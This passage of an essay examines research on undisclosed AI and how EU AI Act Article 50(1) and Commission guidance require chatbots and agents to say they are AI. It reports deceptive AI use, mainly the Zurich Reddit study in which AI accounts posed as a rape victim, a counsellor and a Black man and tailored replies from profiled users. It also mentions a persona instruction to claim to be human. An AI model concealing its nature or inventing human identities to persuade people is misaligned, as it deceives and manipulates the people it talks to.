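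The same numbers also support the case for disclosure. If about four in five sales disappear once buyers know they are dealing with an AI, most of those sales depended on buyers not knowing. The AI HLEG had a similar concern when it listed influence among the harms of confusing humans with machines. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, responding to the cooperation study, told Nature Middle East (2019) that a right to know should be the default in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

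Which reading fits better depends on who benefited when people didn't know they were dealing with an AI. In the game, players who cooperated more also earned more, so those who distrusted the bot mostly hurt themselves. In the sales calls, the researchers counted purchases, which aren't necessarily good for the customer. Some customers who declined after disclosure may have missed a useful product because of a prejudice against machines, while others may have avoided one they didn't need. Researchers could distinguish these cases by following up with buyers months later, though the answer would matter mainly to people who would regulate concealment only where it does harm.

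### The undisclosed comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were in an experiment. On the forum, users award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, although the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI.

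Some of the accounts claimed personal experience that no machine has. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first estimated the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to help tailor the reply to them.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. This is weak evidence of how persuasive AI is. The human baseline came from ordinary commenters, many of whom write a quick line or arrive late, rather than from people randomly assigned to write a serious reply to the same posts. Posters award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether their changes of mind lasted. The invented biographies may also have caused some of the effect that the researchers attributed to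 the arguments.

The study is even weaker evidence about concealment. No account disclosed that it was an AI, so the study can't show how many deltas the comments would have earned if they had been labelled as AI-written.

The researchers informed the moderators only after finishing the experiment. The moderators told the forum's users in April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Many users were angry, and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts.

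Before the study, the university's ethics commission had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. Afterwards, the commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review of such studies. It initially defended the project as yielding important insights at minimal risk. The university later announced that the researchers had decided not to publish.

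The reaction is better evidence about covert AI than the deltas are. Users of this forum had asked strangers to change their minds, and many had received decent arguments. They still felt wronged, because they had gone there to argue with people. Anger on a forum is weaker evidence than a survey, but this anger is hard to explain if concealment matters only when it leads to a bad outcome.

### Does a label protect people?

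Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labelling political messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert did, and gave a third no information about the author.

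The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the label made no significant difference, although 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could still have a small protective effect but not a large one, at least for messages of this kind. However, older participants responded somewhat less to the AI label than to the human one.

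The experiment is limited by its fairly narrow topics, its single dry and factual message, and its flattering label. The label "expert AI model" may reassure people who would be put off by "written by a bot". The experiment is also not an exact comparison of hidden and disclosed AI, because 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that an AI had written the message.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, covers earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human author was an expert. In another, people thought an AI adviser was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. A label made little difference when messages were tailored to the reader's personality.

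When an AI label doesn't change how persuasive a text is, that can count against disclosure rules, since people remain as open to persuasion as before. It can also mean that people had judged the argument on its merits, and that their false belief about its author had done no harm. The AI HLEG's claim about influence is therefore better supported for sales and cooperation, where people rely on the other party, than for written arguments, which they can assess for themselves.

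People can't assess sympathy in that way, and labels clearly affect how they respond to it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, varied who wrote a reply and who the recipient believed wrote it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants. All the replies were written by AI, but people rated them as more empathetic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written.

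Rubin and colleagues also found that people who suspected a human of using AI help rated the reply lower, though nobody had suggested this to them. This finding is relevant to the bank employee who sends AI-drafted apologies. Again, the label can be seen either as taking away comfort that the words alone would have given or as correcting a mistaken belief that someone cared.

### Companion chatbots and reminders

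Users of companion chatbots become attached to them without the confusion between humans and machines that the AI HLEG feared would lead to attachment. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), most users of the companion app Replika described emotional connections like those with people, or stronger, while remaining ambivalent about what the chatbot was. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 51% of the chatbot users surveyed called their chatbot a friend, companion, romantic partner or something similar. These users chose their chatbots, so the figures don't apply to the general public, and neither study shows whether concealment would deepen the bond. Still, they show that a notice at the start is not enough to prevent attachment.

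Repeated reminders that a chatbot is an AI, which California requires for minors, are meant to keep people from losing sight of this during a long and intimate conversation. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders could backfire. People who turn to a chatbot because they are isolated may feel lonelier when it keeps telling them that it is not a person, and those in distress could be at particular risk.

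Both arguments are plausible, and the experiments so far don't show which is right. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or do something without AI for three weeks. That design can show how companion use affects people's social lives, but not how a reminder affects someone who is already attached. A direct test would have to vary the reminders among regular users and measure loneliness as well as hours of use. It would also have to test the two parts of the Californian message separately, because a reminder to take a break might help a teenager who would only be hurt by being told "I am not human."

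## How the EU AI Act turned the concern into a legal duty

The AI HLEG returned to covert AI in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, published on 26 June 2019, less than three months after it finished the Ethics Guidelines. It asked the EU to consider requiring anyone who deployed an AI system to disclose that it was not human if people were reasonably likely to mistake it for a human. The recommendations dropped the Guidelines' alternative of letting people ask whether they were dealing with an AI system.

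In February 2020 the European Commission wrote in its White Paper on AI that citizens should be clearly informed when they interact with an AI system, unless this is immediately obvious. It put a similar rule into Article 52 of its proposal for an AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, revised the article, and it became Article 50 of the final Act in 2024.

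| Text | Who must act | When people must be told | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines, April 2019 | AI practitioners | Always, or when they ask | None |
| Recommendations, June 2019 | Deployers | When they are likely to take the system for a human | None |
| Proposal, April 2021, Article 52(1) | Providers | When they interact with the system | Obvious from the context; fighting crime |
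| AI Act, 2024, Article 50(1) | Providers | When they interact with the system directly | Obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person; fighting crime, with safeguards |

The AI HLEG's influence on this duty is only partly documented. Recital 27 of the Act cites the Ethics Guidelines and summarises their transparency requirement, including the point that people should be aware when they interact with an AI system. That point comes from the rule under "Communication", not the passage on covert AI. The Commission's memorandum to the 2021 proposal also credits the guidelines, but for the requirements on high-risk systems. Recital 132, which explains the reasons for Article 50(1), refers to risks of impersonation and deception but does not mention the group. The covert AI passage may well have influenced the article, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove it, since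 California had already legislated on bots and Duplex had drawn wide attention to the issue.

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the proposal in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They doubted that market surveillance authorities, which mostly check product safety, were suited to tasks such as looking for synthetic content on social networks. They also objected that people affected by AI systems had no right to complain to these authorities, and warned that the Act could stop member states from passing stricter rules.

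The final text partly met these objections. Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a violation lodge a complaint, though it does not guarantee them a decision. Article 50(6) preserves other transparency duties that EU or national law imposes on deployers. But market surveillance authorities still do most of the enforcement.

### Article 50(1) step by step

The duty falls on the provider, who must design the AI system to inform people that they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), its non-binding guidance on Article 50, explain who counts as a provider. A company that sells a finished chatbot is a provider, and so is a bank that builds one for its own customers. A company that retrains someone else's system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider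 of the new system. Providers outside the EU are also covered if people use the system's output in the EU.

A small shop that buys a chatbot and uses it unchanged is only a deployer, so it isn't responsible for a design it can't change. But Article 50(1) also doesn't bind a shop that hides the seller's notice and gives the chatbot a human name. EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices, might cover that case.

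The system must be intended to interact directly with people. The European Commission takes interaction to mean a two-way exchange, which the system may start and which can be as short as one question and one reply. Spam filters and automatic out-of-office emails don't qualify. Article 50 also doesn't cover a program that scores a loan application before a clerk writes the reply. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a separate rule, Article 26(11), will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps make decisions about them.

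No notice is necessary if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes are also exempt. The European Commission gives the example of an AI undercover agent. It extends this exception to public authorities other than the police if a law clearly specifies the purpose and protects third parties. The exception does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes a statement from a burglary victim must disclose that it is an AI. The Ethics Guidelines had no such exception, although the Conference of European Churches had raised the point in the consultation.

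The Act doesn't apply to AI systems whose only purpose is scientific research. Researchers who build a talking AI to test whether people can distinguish it from a human therefore don't have to tell participants that it is an AI. The exclusion could conceivably also cover an experiment like the one on Reddit, though research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, to meet any applicable accessibility rules, and to be given no later than the first interaction. According to the European Commission, this means each person's first interaction with the system, and the notice should appear at least once at the start of a session. Disclosure after the sale, which protected revenue in the experiment with sales calls, would be too late.

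Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A corporation with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000.

The rest of Article 50 requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. It also requires deployers to label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest, and to tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that became applicable on 27 July 2026 according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), delayed the marking duty until 2 December for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. It did not delay Article 50(1), so both existing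 and new chatbots had to comply from 2 August.

### How the Commission reads the duty

The Commission approved the text of its draft transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. The cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), says the guidelines would apply only once formally adopted, when all the translations were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November (InfoEUROPA, *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa*, 2026). The adopted guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

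The European Commission would allow the obviousness exception only where "almost no doubt" remains. It reasons that people who know that chatbots exist do not necessarily recognise one when they meet it, which fits the results of the Turing tests. A provider relying on the exception must first work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the target audience, and then what an average member of that group would notice.

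Its examples of obvious cases are mostly systems for trained users, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers or a diagnostic tool for health professionals. Computer-controlled characters in a single-player game also qualify if every player can tell that nobody else is taking part. A help-desk chatbot does not qualify if customers may think a person is answering. Neither does a robotic pet that looks so real that people may mistake it for a live animal.

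A company could challenge this reading. The Act refers to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, while the Commission lowers that standard when children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to be in the audience, as they are for nearly every service open to the public. A chatbot that most adults recognise at once would probably still need a notice, but adding one costs so little that few providers have much reason to go to court.

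A notice in the terms and conditions fails because people often don't read them. The European Commission also rejects other half-measures when a provider uses them alone:

- a watermark that only software can detect;
- the word "assistant", which could describe a person;
- a general statement that a website uses AI;
- a technical remark that a system "uses LLMs", which many people would not understand.

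It suggests a plain sentence, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", near where people type. It also recommends keeping notices proportionate, since people stop noticing banners that appear everywhere.

One notice at the start is usually enough, but the system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. Providers therefore have to both inform people and ensure that the system discloses this when asked, which the Ethics Guidelines had offered as alternatives. A persona instruction to claim to be human, like the one ChatGPT drafted for the Finnish Turing test, would clearly break this rule in a commercial product.

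In its guidelines, the European Commission considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings. These include companion chatbots, to which users may become attached, and services that deal with vulnerable people or give financial or health advice. Unlike California's rule for minors, the guidelines set no interval. That leaves providers unsure how often to remind users, but it allows for adjustment if reminders make isolated users lonelier, as some researchers fear.

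The guidelines go furthest on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases or negotiating contracts. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The law firm publication Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier draft, noted that the Act never uses the word "agent" and that the Commission had decided against adding agents to it through the Omnibus. The duty to disclose whom an agent acts for has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose that it is artificial, because Article 50(1) mentions only the latter.

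The European Commission also suggests that, where feasible, agents prove their identity with electronic credentials, such as those from the EU's digital identity wallets. These credentials resemble the Stanford researchers' token, and a dishonest operator could leave them out just as easily.

AI drafts that a human reviews and sends are a borderline case. Article 50(1) does not cover customer service staff who use AI tools to help them write to customers, because the customer is dealing with the staff and not with the system. But the European Commission warns companies not to use the possibility of human review to avoid the duty. AI-written replies are exempt from disclosure only if humans have "properly reviewed" and sent them and are the customer's main contact.

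Drafts that the bank employee reads before sending therefore need no label, but an employee who approves hundreds an hour unread probably does not count as a reviewer. The guidance on Article 50(1) doesn't define a proper review. For published texts, which come under a different part of the article, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, and a spelling check is not enough. A regulator might apply the same test to the bank, but the bank can reasonably argue that a reply about a lost card needs less scrutiny than a newspaper article.

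### An AI agent books a table

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a table at a restaurant. The agent calls, and the waiter who answers hears a voice that sounds human.

Under the Ethics Guidelines, the waiter should know that the caller is a machine, but the developer could comply by having the agent answer truthfully if asked, and a busy waiter probably won't ask. The separate rule that AI systems should not represent themselves as humans would count against giving the agent a human name and biography, but it is less clear whether it would rule out a natural voice with a few hesitations. The developer would face no penalty under the Guidelines for ignoring either rule.

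Under Article 50, the developer is the provider and must build the disclosure into the agent. The interaction is direct, and the waiter is a natural person even though he answers on behalf of a business. The exception for obvious AI doesn't apply, because a convincing voice makes the AI harder to recognise. The European Commission expects a spoken statement at the start of a phone call, and a distinctive tone alone is not enough. "Hello, I'm Ms Novak's assistant" would not be sufficient, since a human assistant could say the same. The agent would meet the requirement by saying "Hello, I'm an AI system calling for Ms Novak", which also identifies the person it represents.

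If the waiter passes the phone to the manager, the agent should introduce itself again, because this is the manager's first interaction with it. If the waiter interrupts to ask whether he is talking to a robot, the agent must tell him the truth. Ms Novak has no duty under Article 50(1). She is using the agent privately, and the article binds only providers in any case.

The restaurant may also have an AI answering its phone. Article 50(1) does not cover exchanges between machines that never reach a human, though Walsh's red flag law would have required the AIs to identify themselves even then. In practice, the calling agent would still identify itself as an AI, because its provider can't know who will pick up.

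The agent can still say "um" once it has introduced itself. The waiter can hang up, but he can't insist on speaking to Ms Novak.

### What changed between the guidelines and the law

The legislators left out some of the Ethics Guidelines' recommendations, including the option of dealing with a human where fundamental rights require it. Article 50 contains no such right, so someone who learns that a benefits office has put a chatbot on its help line may still have no way to reach an official.

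Article 50 also does not require the careful ethical assessment of human-like robots that the guidelines called for. The European Commission includes humanoid robots and avatars under the disclosure duty, and a realistic appearance makes it harder to claim that they are obviously AI. But a provider that discloses may make a robot as lifelike as it wants, subject to the Act's other rules, because a notice under Article 50 does not make an otherwise prohibited system lawful.

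The law is stricter than the guidelines mainly because companies have to follow it and can be fined if they don't. It also requires disclosure even when nobody asks, and the Commission interprets it as including duties to respond when people are confused and to name the person or organisation an AI agent acts for. But the law has exceptions for obvious cases and for law enforcement that the 2019 guidelines lacked. The exception for obvious cases takes little protection away from people if authorities apply it as narrowly as the Commission wants. The law enforcement exception permits the kind of hidden AI that worried the expert group, but only where a law authorises it.

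Enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). National authorities handle most cases. The EU's AI Office handles those where one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and those involving AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Some national regulators have started by explaining the rules. Slovenia's AKOS, for example, tells providers when a system counts as interactive and what they then have to disclose. It is too early to judge how strictly authorities will apply the article, because four months is a short time for an investigation to end in a fine, let alone for a dispute to reach the Court of Justice.

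Complaints will probably reveal the more obvious violations first, since people who never suspect they are dealing with a machine have nothing to report. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative. Because the duty concerns the product's design, an inspector can open a chatbot, or answer a call from a booking agent, and check whether it discloses that it is an AI.
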